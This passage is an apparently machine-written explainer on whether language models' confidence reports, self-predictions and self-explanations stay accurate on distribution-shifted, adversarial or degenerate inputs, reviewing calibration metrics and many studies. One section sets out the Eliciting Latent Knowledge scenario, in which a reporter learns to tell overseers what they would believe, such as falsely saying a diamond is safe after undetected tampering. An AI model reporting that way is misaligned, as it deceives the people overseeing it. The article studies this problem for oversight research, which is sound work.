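# Does AI models' self-knowledge break down on unusual inputs?

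## What would it mean for a model to know itself, and which inputs count as unusual?

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that after further training can hold a conversation, write code and carry out tasks. Users can also ask it how sure it is of an answer, what it would do in some situation, or why it chose one option over another. A self-report is any statement the model produces about its own confidence, behaviour, reasoning or internal state. Self-knowledge is the accuracy of those reports, measured against what the model actually does or computes.

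This definition doesn't require awareness. Psychologists call the corresponding human ability metacognition, and researchers have applied the word to language models without agreeing on what it means there. In their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that researchers use it for everything from revising a draft answer to evaluating competence from internal representations. Accuracy is a narrower idea that an experimenter can score.

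The people who oversee models (developers, auditors, companies that deploy them) would like to rely on self-reports because asking a model takes little effort. These reports would be most useful on untested inputs, where nobody has checked whether they are accurate.

### Confidence, self-prediction and self-explanation

A model asked when a local bridge opened may answer "1931" and add that it is 70% sure. The 70% is a stated confidence, a probability or rating of certainty that the model writes out. According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 commercial models, a downstream system could use a reliable figure to decide when to pass the question to a stronger model, decline to answer, call in a human reviewer, or use extra computation only on hard cases. Researchers can also estimate confidence without asking the model, from the probability it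 assigns to its answer or from how often its repeated attempts agree. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish confidence, which applies to one particular answer, from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all possible answers.

In self-prediction, a model forecasts its own behavior before it acts. For example, a shop about to put a model on its help desk might ask it how often it would abandon a correct statement of the refund policy if a customer kept insisting it was wrong. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured something similar, how often models abandon correct exam answers under pushback, and compared the results with the models' own forecasts. Developers want such forecasts for situations that are expensive to stage and hard to measure, especially long interactions in which a model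 uses tools or deals with several parties.

A self-explanation is a model's account of how or why it reached an output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that assesses two patients for heart disease and gives different answers, although the patients differ only in age. Age must have made the difference, so an explanation that omits it is misleading, however sensible it sounds. Auditors could use accurate explanations to "anticipate, debug, and contest" decisions, as *Introspective Coupling* (2026) puts it. An explanation can be useful even when the behaviour it describes is bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that reports refusing a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". That is a poor policy, but if the report is true, an auditor can tell which harmless requests the model will refuse and which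 harmful ones it will let through.

Experimenters test each kind of report differently. They compare a model's confidence with whether its answer was right, its prediction of its own behavior with what it then did, and its explanation of its behavior with how it behaves when someone changes the input slightly.

### Unusual for what?

"Unusual input" covers three situations. One is distribution shift, where the inputs differ from those used to train or tune a model or method. A developer might choose a confidence threshold using English exam questions, then open the service to pupils who write in Wolof. The pupils' questions are well formed and asked in good faith.

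An adversarial input is one that someone designed to make the model fail. A familiar example is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give.

Degenerate inputs are missing, garbled, unanswerable or otherwise malformed, and they can occur without an attacker, as when a user asks for a summary of an attachment but forgets to attach it. Liu and colleagues describe a medical benchmark, MetaMedQA, that includes malformed questions and questions about fictional concepts. *ConfidenceBench* includes a subtler kind, such as a question about what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. The question is clear and has a true answer, but a model can't work it out unless it has had direct access to that fact.

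Whether an input is unusual depends on what the model has seen before, which is hard to establish for models trained on much of the public internet. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on machine-written stories expected to contain no spelling mistakes. A single typo was entirely new to that model, though it is routine for a commercial chatbot. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that even for a broadly trained model, the task rule, prompt style, tool interface or safety policy can change, so a model may look robust only because the benchmark resembles its training data.

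An input can also be unusual relative to the data used to tune a method that an overseer adds on top of the model, such as a threshold, a correction formula or a trained classifier. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model on trivia questions to predict whether it would answer correctly, then tested the predictions on Python code. Code was new to the predictor, although it made up about 10% of the model's original training data. Inputs can also be unfamiliar to the model but familiar to the method. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, fitted a separate confidence correction for each of 16 African languages. Usable web text in these languages is scarce, so the questions were unfamiliar to the models, but the correction had been tuned on exactly that kind of question. An experiment on "out-of-distribution"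 inputs may therefore test the model, the method or both, and a failure of one is not evidence about the other.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with accuracy: of the answers that a model gives at 80%, 80% are right. The usual summary of how far a model departs from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, adopted as their main measure. To compute it, one sorts n answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

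ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the m-th group, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in it, acc is the share of those answers that are right, and conf is their average confidence. A score of zero is perfect. The result depends somewhat on how one groups the answers. Because the formula drops the sign, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report the plain average of confidence minus correctness, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence.

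Discrimination is a different property: whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is overall. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order matters, so halving every confidence figure would not change the AUROC.

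The two measures can disagree badly. A model might state 99% confidence on half of its answers and get 90% of those right, but state 95% on the other half and get only 10% right. Its confidence is too high in both halves, and its ECE is a very poor 0.47, but its AUROC is 0.90. A reviewer who learned to check every answer with stated confidence below 97% would catch nine in ten errors.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, gives the reverse case. Model A states 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is near zero, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Model B is right 80% of the time, and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.16, much worse than Model A's, but its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

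Real measurements show the same split. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers had statistically indistinguishable ECEs, 0.036 and 0.043, though measured on somewhat different sets of questions. But agreement had more than twice the resolution, meaning that it was far better at separating answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. Grimbly's correction lowered the average ECE in African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. It could not change how the answers ranked by confidence, so the share of questions that the models could answer while staying within their English error rate remained about 7.5%. A low ECE after such a correction is no reason to think that the model has become better at identifying its own mistakes.

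### How a good average hides the unusual inputs

Suppose a model handles 10,000 inputs, of which 9,900 are ordinary and 100 are unusual. On each ordinary input it states a confidence of 0.95, and it gets 95% of them right. On the unusual inputs its stated confidence falls only to 0.92, but its accuracy falls to 40%.

The gap is zero on the ordinary inputs and 0.52 on the unusual ones, which make up one hundredth of the total. The ECE is therefore 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.52 = 0.0052, which most developers would consider very good. But a reviewer who checks only answers with a stated confidence below 0.90 would miss all 60 of the model's errors on the unusual inputs, because the model stated a confidence of at least 0.90 for each of them.

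One remedy is to report the worst gap instead of the average. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, recommends this maximum calibration error for risk-averse uses because an average can hide large errors. It helps here only if the grouping happens to separate the unusual inputs from the rest. With the common choice of ten equal confidence bands, 0.92 and 0.95 both fall in the top band, so the maximum error is also 0.0052. Scoring the 100 unusual inputs separately does expose the problem, but someone must first identify them.

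The example also shows that a report can be informative and still be useless under a particular rule. Confidence was three points lower on the unusual inputs, and a threshold of 0.93 would have sent all 100 of them to the reviewer and none of the rest. But someone who had tuned the rule on ordinary inputs would have had no reason to choose 0.93.

### Four things that can happen to a self-report

The model gets 40 of the 100 unusual inputs right. Its confidence stays accurate if it drops to about 0.40 on average and remains higher on the right answers than on the wrong ones. In that case the inputs are hard for the model but pose no special problem for oversight.

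Confidence may instead drop too far, say to 0.15. This excess caution leads people to review answers unnecessarily and discard good ones. *ConfidenceBench* found this pattern among strong models on its unknowable questions. The models defaulted to 25% confidence, the chance that a blind guess among four options is right, although they guessed right far more often than that.

Or a model's stated confidence may hardly drop at all, leaving the model overconfident. Even low stated confidence can be a large overestimate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to guess people's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. On the hardest version, where a guess had to land within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average but had a 9.6% chance of being right.

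The remaining possibility is that the report stops carrying information, because the model gives the same figure, or figures that vary at random, to right and wrong answers alike. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would cave in to pushback, it forecast 0% for every exam subject. The forecast was too low, and because it never varied, it couldn't show which subjects were riskier. This is an error in ranking, whereas caution and overconfidence are errors in level, and a report can have both. An overseer can correct for a wrong level by moving the threshold, but only if the ranking still separates right answers from wrong ones.

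Self-explanations fit the same scheme with some adjustment. Mayne and colleagues let an observer predict a model's behaviour on a related case, first without the model's explanation and then with it. An explanation is uninformative if it doesn't improve the predictions, and misleading if it makes them worse, in which case an overseer would be better off without it.

### Why the task itself has to be part of the comparison

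When a model's reports get worse on unusual inputs, its answers have usually got worse too, and that alone can lower its self-knowledge scores even if its self-knowledge is intact. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) illustrates this with an extreme case from human psychology. Someone who performs a two-choice task at chance is right half the time, but only by luck, so their discrimination between right and wrong answers must also be at chance, however good their insight.

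Calibration has a similar weakness. Michael and colleagues note that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. If confidence tracks accuracy only noisily, a model will be more overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even if the way it arrives at its confidence stays the same.

In Grimbly's study, the apparent drop in self-knowledge between languages depends on which questions are compared. Across seven models, the AUROC was 0.82 on exam questions in English and 0.60 on the same questions in African languages, where accuracy was half as high. But the AUROC was only 0.54 on the hardest tenth of the English questions, and the gap between languages nearly vanished when Grimbly restricted the English set to questions hard enough to match the African accuracy. Most of the gap returned when Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty in English.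 Even then, the models were less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so Grimbly leaves open whether their confidence is weaker or the questions are simply harder for them in those languages.

Some measures try to correct for task performance. Fleming and Lau define metacognitive efficiency as how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, divided by how well an ideal observer with the same task performance could separate them. A value of 0.7 means that the person's confidence leaves 30% of the available evidence unused. Cacioli objects that this formula assumes a choice between two alternatives, which open-ended questions do not offer, and instead measures the fraction of uncertainty about whether an answer is correct that is removed by knowing the confidence.

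Which explanation is right affects what to do next. As Cacioli observes, a model that cannot do the task needs better training data or a better design, while one that does the task well but monitors itself badly needs its confidence corrected. The difference may not matter to a reviewer who has to decide today whether to trust an answer, since the errors go undetected either way. Self-prediction requires the same care, because a model can predict its own behavior correctly when all models behave alike, without any privileged access (information about itself that an outside observer with the same data lacks).

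## Why might self-knowledge fail on the same inputs as the task itself?

Suppose a user who has been discussing towns in Texas asks a model for the population of Paris, meaning the one in Texas. The model gives the population of the French capital and says it is 98% sure. That confidence would be reasonable if the user had meant the French capital. But the same network produced both the answer and the confidence figure, so misreading the question made both wrong.

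This shared cause is the simplest reason to expect self-knowledge to fail along with the task. But an unfamiliar input might also weaken the signals inside the network and so lower the model's confidence, or the model might catch the mistake when it checks its answer. These possibilities would lead to different errors.

### When calibration carries over to new inputs

Let C be the confidence that a model states, and let Y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In these symbols, calibration on a set of test inputs P is P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c at every confidence level c. The model will also be calibrated on a new set Q only if answers with the same confidence have the same accuracy in both sets:

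Q(Y = 1 | C = c) = P(Y = 1 | C = c)

This has to hold at every confidence level that occurs in Q. If Q contains a level that does not occur in P, the test provides no evidence about it. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, call a classifier invariant if it meets this condition across several domains. They prove that a classifier that is calibrated in each domain is invariant, and that one correction function can calibrate an invariant classifier in all the domains.

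A model can meet the condition even when questions get harder. It might state 50% confidence for most answers on a hard exam and 90% on an easy one, and it stays calibrated on both as long as half of the 50% answers and nine in ten of the 90% answers are right. But misreading questions does violate the condition. Suppose that in a new deployment the model misreads one in five of the questions it answers with 90% confidence, and gets all of those wrong. Its accuracy at that level falls from 90% to 72%. Relabelling 90% as 72% would make the model calibrated at that level in the new deployment but underconfident in the old one, so no single correction works for both.

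Pooled test results can hide such a violation. In an example from Wald and colleagues, a classifier gives some patients a 90% probability of illness, but the true rate among them is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another. If each hospital contributes the same number of these patients, the pooled rate is 90%. The classifier may be relying on something that varies between hospitals, such as the marks technicians put on X-rays.

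Testing calibration separately in each domain helps to a limited extent. A classifier that is calibrated in several domains is also calibrated on any mixture of them. Wald and colleagues prove that, barring rare coincidences, a linear classifier with normally distributed features must ignore its unreliable features if it is calibrated in more than twice as many domains as there are such features. It will then stay calibrated in every other domain of the same type. That proof does not extend to language models, so a model that is well calibrated on a dozen ordinary subjects may still be poorly calibrated on a kind of input that none of them contained.

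### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

The transfer condition does not determine whether confidence will be too high or too low, but a well-known theorem suggests it will be too high. The theorem, from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), concerns classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, the score of class k is a linear function of the input x plus a constant, vₖ·x + aₖ.

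Now multiply x by a larger and larger number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, the lead of the top class k over any other class l is

α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + (aₖ − aₗ)

and this grows in proportion to α. The softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, gives the top class a probability of 1 / (1 + Σₗ exp(−leadₗ)), where the sum runs over the other classes. As every lead grows, this probability approaches 1. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only slows the approach.

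The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that the network is piecewise linear, no two classes have the same linear part in a region, and the inputs can grow without limit. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover images, but Hein and colleagues found similar behaviour there. They scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. After they forced the scaled images back into the valid brightness range, ordinarily trained networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

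Unscaled noise had a much milder effect. The digit network's average confidence was 0.99 on real digits and 0.46 on random noise, and its confidence separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. When the experimenters altered the noise to maximise confidence, average confidence on the noise rose to 1.00 and the AUROC fell to 0.03. A network that is appropriately unsure about random noise can therefore still be certain about noise designed to raise its confidence.

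The theorem is at most an analogy for chatbots, because words cannot be multiplied by a number and language models contain normalisation layers that rescale their internal signals. Growing confidence is not inevitable in classifiers either. Hein and colleagues prove that in another type, the radial basis function network, confidence evens out across the classes far from the training data.

### When outputs drift towards an average

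Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found nearly the opposite pattern. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on less familiar versions, such as sketches of objects that a network had learned from photographs. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small separate model to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The easier this was, the closer the main network's predictions came to a single fixed output, which resembled the best constant guess:

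f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ are the training labels, L is the training loss, and f is a constant output, the same for every input. For an ordinary classifier, the best constant output is the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, that means 10% confidence in each.

The proposed mechanism is that unfamiliar inputs produce internal signals that line up poorly with the network's weights, so the signals shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the bias terms, which are constants the network adds whatever the input is. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the bias terms alone produced an output close to the best single guess for all inputs.

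When a network falls back on a constant guess for unfamiliar inputs, whether it looks cautious depends on the guess. If 95% of the scans in a training set were healthy, the best constant guess is "healthy" with 95% confidence, which would be badly overconfident in a clinic where half the patients are ill. The best guess also depends on the training objective. In one experiment, a network could name one of ten classes or abstain, and it received +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. A blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. Networks trained to predict these rewards abstained more as the images became less familiar. Standard classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining had never been the correct label in their training.

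Even when drift makes a model more cautious, it makes the model's confidence reports more alike. An overseer can tell from uniformly low confidence that a batch of inputs is unusual, but not which answers are right.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial images and speckled noise on photographs of faces both made the internal signals larger and pushed predictions away from the constant. A network trained to estimate age gave higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

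*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), a reply, argues that both accounts are correct, but for different networks. Outputs converge when inputs have many dimensions, normalisation limits the internal signals, and a softmax keeps the outputs between 0 and 1. They diverge when a network without normalisation produces unrestricted numbers from a few input variables. One such network, trained on x² between −3 and 3, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

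This explains why some numerical predictions grow without limit and others don't, but it doesn't fully reconcile Kang's findings with Hein's. Hein's classifiers also end in a softmax, which stops a probability from exceeding 1 but lets it get arbitrarily close. For classifiers, the size of the internal signals seems to matter more. An input that shrinks them moves the output towards the constant, while one that enlarges them in a direction the network already uses can produce near-certainty. Accidental damage will often shrink the signals, but the speckled faces show that it can also enlarge them, which is what an attacker will aim to do.

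Checking whether several networks agree is not a reliable remedy. When Rocha and colleagues tested a group of networks on an inverse-square function outside the training range, the disagreement among them was only 9% as large as their error, because they had all extrapolated in straight lines in the same direction.

Developers can control a version of the drift in language models. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia, changing only how they labelled the training questions. When every label was the true answer, the model made up answers to unfamiliar test questions. When they instead used "I don't know" as the label for questions the original model couldn't answer, the fine-tuned model gave that response more often as test questions became less familiar. Assigning the same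 number of "I don't know" labels at random removed this link with familiarity.

They also trained models to judge whether a given answer was correct, which is close to what a confidence report requires. The models learned to accept unfamiliar answers, right or wrong, when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, and to reject them when all were incorrect. So a model's reports on unfamiliar questions may be confident or cautious depending on how its developers labelled such questions. Training that never includes a missing image also cannot reward a model for reporting one.

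### A reporter that learns what people would believe

In the cases so far, the network lacks a usable signal that something is wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that has the information but still gives a false report.

In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor receives the start of a camera recording and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that appear to keep the diamond safe. But a plan might involve tampering with the camera, so that the video shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict this video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

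The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, including obvious tampering. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

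People judge the training cases correctly, so the two reporters give identical answers and have the same training loss. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, in which case the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the people who labelled the training cases had made mistakes, the human simulator would have scored better, because it would have reproduced those mistakes.

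Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one given the system's own model of the world. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that is optimal for the training objective simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that selects only for capability may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator. For example, a model trained on correct labels for simple code could learn either to detect bugs or to predict what a human engineer would say, and the two would differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

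The theorem shows that honesty can't be guaranteed, but not how often training produces a simulator. Real training methods might favour either honest reporters or simulators, though it is difficult to favour honest reporters deliberately. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the state as a random number to choose among situations that a person would consider possible. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight quality, in the hope that it can then answer as an ideal evaluator would want.

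The argument implies that self-reports will be accurate where people can check them and overconfident where a wrong answer looks right to people. The same applies to training a model to confess misbehaviour. A probe (a small classifier trained to read a property from the model's internal activations) might find the truth behind a false report if the model has learned to simulate people, but the activations may not contain the truth if the model has simply misread the question.

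### When judging an answer is easier than producing it

A model might still recognise a bad answer even when it can't produce a good one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual argument for reasoning tasks, which is that solving a problem requires finding a whole chain of steps that fit together, while checking a solution only requires testing whether the steps are valid.

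Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a version of this for language models in general. They turn a model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. They then test the judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half errors drawn at random. With V as the set of valid statements, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

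generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures a form of miscalibration that is typically small after initial training. If δ is small and there are far more possible errors than valid statements, then when the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the generator is wrong at least about 20% of the time.

This helps less with self-reports, because the judge has to reject random errors, whereas a self-report assesses the model's own answer. If the model often gives a particular wrong answer, it assigns that answer a high probability, so this judge would accept it. For facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthday of someone absent from the training data, the model judges answers no better than chance and almost never produces the right one.

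In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught 150 invented facts to eight open models. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and they retained that ability better than recall when training moved on to unrelated facts. With very little exposure to a fact, a model can do neither, and with enough exposure it can do both, so it is better at recognising answers than producing them only in between. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was in that middle range for basketball games from around 2013. It could produce the correct score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

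Models had more trouble rejecting plausible errors. When asked about past music charts, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the open models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Models could also be cautious about answering but not about judging answers. The small GPT-5.4 Nano declined most recall questions on thinly covered topics, but it did not decline to judge proposed answers to them.

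Judging answers should therefore work best on problems whose solutions a model can check step by step, and on facts it has half learned. It helps less with near misses, and least when the model has misread the input. For example, a model that mistakes another Paris for the French capital can check its population figure against everything it has learned about the capital and find nothing wrong.

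## Does a model's confidence stay accurate when the subject or difficulty changes?

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted photographs from two standard image collections in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. The models' accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased.

Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant chosen on ordinary data, worked well on slightly distorted images, but the calibration error rose significantly as the distortion increased. Combining the predictions of ten separately trained networks held up best under heavy distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so the advantage did not come from size alone.

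The trivia-trained predictor of Kadavath and colleagues gave an early sign that ranking might carry over better than calibration in language models. On arithmetic, story completion and Python code, it still separated the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Its estimate also rose when the prompt contained a relevant source document or a useful hint for a maths problem, although its training had included neither kind of material.

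Models were not always worse calibrated on harder subjects. Kadavath and colleagues measured the probabilities that models without chat training gave to lettered options across a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, and found no noticeable link between accuracy and calibration. A small change of format had a larger effect, with both accuracy and calibration dropping significantly when they replaced one of the options with "none of the above".

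### When the level drifts but the ranking survives

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state their confidence on one subject and tested them on others. They used two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, and 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and rewards for good attempts shape its later behaviour. In every attempt the model stated its confidence twice, before it started reasoning and after it had answered. Each figure earned a reward of

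1 − (p − t)²

where p is the stated confidence and t is a target. For the figure given before reasoning, the target was the share of attempts at that problem that succeeded. For the figure given after answering, it was 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A separate reward for right answers stopped the model from scoring well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

The table shows how confident the models said they were after answering, both before and after this training. GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions, TriviaQA has general trivia questions, and SimpleQA has short factual questions that these models almost always got wrong.

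| Model and test set | Accuracy after training | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, new maths problems | 78.0% | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 |
| 30B, new maths problems | 81.7% | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
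| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

On TriviaQA, the larger model's calibration error was five times as high as on maths, yet its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones even better than on maths. An overseer can work with that. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, argues that many shifts are of this kind: the questions get harder overall, but the model's sense of which are easier remains informative. One can then add the same constant δ to the log-odds of every confidence figure:

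log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + δ

With δ = −1.35, for example, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.70 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.38. The correction doesn't change how answers rank by confidence. To choose δ, the overseer needs to know roughly how accurate the model is in the new setting. Checking 100 randomly chosen answers gives an estimate of that accuracy with a standard error of at most five percentage points.

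When nobody can check a model's answers, agreement between repeated answers can stand in for correctness. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, had nine reasoning models answer each question in a tuning set twice and recorded whether the two answers matched. Their method uses these matches to adjust a raw confidence score, which in the main version comes from a small predictor that reads the model's internal activations. If the second answer matches 70% of the time among answers with a raw score near 0.9, the method relabels 0.9 as 0.7. After tuning, it needs only one answer per question.

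They then tuned the method on some languages and tested it on others, and did the same between two sets of maths problems and among three sets of factual questions. The method's average calibration error was 0.076 across languages, compared with 0.175 for the models' stated confidence. It was 0.095 compared with 0.135 across maths sets, and 0.157 compared with 0.398 across factual sets. The method had been more accurate when the tuning and test questions came from the same source, with errors of 0.046 on maths and 0.119 on factual questions. Its mathematical guarantee also no longer holds when the sources differ.

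A simpler version adjusted the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer, without training a predictor. It was the better calibrated of the two versions when the tuning and test questions matched. But when it was tuned on one maths set and tested on the other, its error was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the uncorrected probabilities, so a correction tuned on the wrong questions can be worse than none.

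### When the level and the ranking both get worse

The smaller *CALIBER* model did less well on GPQA than on trivia. Its AUROC fell from 0.806 on maths to 0.585 on GPQA, almost the same as before calibration training. The training had lowered its confidence to a more realistic level but had not made that confidence more useful for finding errors.

SimpleQA was harder still. The larger model answered 5% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.399. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 45%. That is much better than the untrained model, which was more than 90% confident on the same reasoning, but it would still badly mislead anyone who took it literally.

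Ordinary training, by contrast, may make a model's confidence less accurate on other subjects. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded the smaller model only for right answers to maths problems, its accuracy on GPQA rose by three points, but its calibration error there rose from 0.419 to 0.609 and its AUROC fell to 0.503. Calibration rewards therefore have to offset the damage that reasoning training does to confidence estimates.

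Tests on the training subject can also fail to show which reward will carry over to other subjects. Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, so that the confidence stated after answering was trained to match the overall success rate. This slightly lowered the smaller model's calibration error on maths, from 0.028 to 0.024, but raised it on SimpleQA from 0.296 to 0.529. A developer with only the maths results would probably have picked the worse method.

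Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, tested the same move from maths to factual questions without changing the model's stated confidence. While they trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 maths problems, they saved its activations and whether each answer was right. They used these records to train a companion, a small separate network that works as a kind of probe, to estimate the chance that an answer is right.

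The companion's average calibration error was 0.103 on maths and 0.104 on five sets of factual questions. Two methods that rewarded the model for accurate stated confidence had errors of 0.105 and 0.139 on maths, which rose to 0.354 and 0.483 on the factual questions. Both still improved on the model's ordinary stated confidence, which had an error of 0.612 on the factual questions.

The companion's ranking did not transfer as well. The best-ranking version's AUROC fell from 0.896 on maths to 0.726 on factual questions. Agreement among ten repeated answers had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.739, but was far too high when used as a confidence score, with a calibration error of 0.322.

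Accuracy on the factual questions was about 31% for all of these methods, so their calibration errors are comparable. Comparing calibration errors can be misleading when accuracy differs. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) ranked models by raw ECE and again after controlling for accuracy. Even on the dataset with the most stable results, the order stayed the same under every check in only half of the cases.

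The companion's calibration may have carried over partly because it had also learned from earlier stages of training, when the model made more mistakes. Ni and colleagues trained an otherwise identical network on the same number of answers, all sampled from the finished model, and its error on factual questions was 0.176. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed a related pattern in image classifiers and fine-tuned language models, whose calibration was best early in training and then worsened while accuracy improved only marginally.

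An overseer needs access to the model's activations to use the companion, and companies that use a commercial model through an interface usually don't have that access. The companion also leaves the model's own statements as overconfident as before, so users who ask the model directly don't benefit.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) compared ways of calibrating language models under distribution shift. Temperature scaling only partly reduced overconfidence, and one training method lowered accuracy on the shifted tests by an average of 21.3 points.

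### When the ranking is lost

Some medical systems search the literature only when a model's confidence is low, on the assumption that those are the questions where a search will help. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested this assumption with Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of 500 multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence mainly as the gap in probability between the model's two most probable answers.

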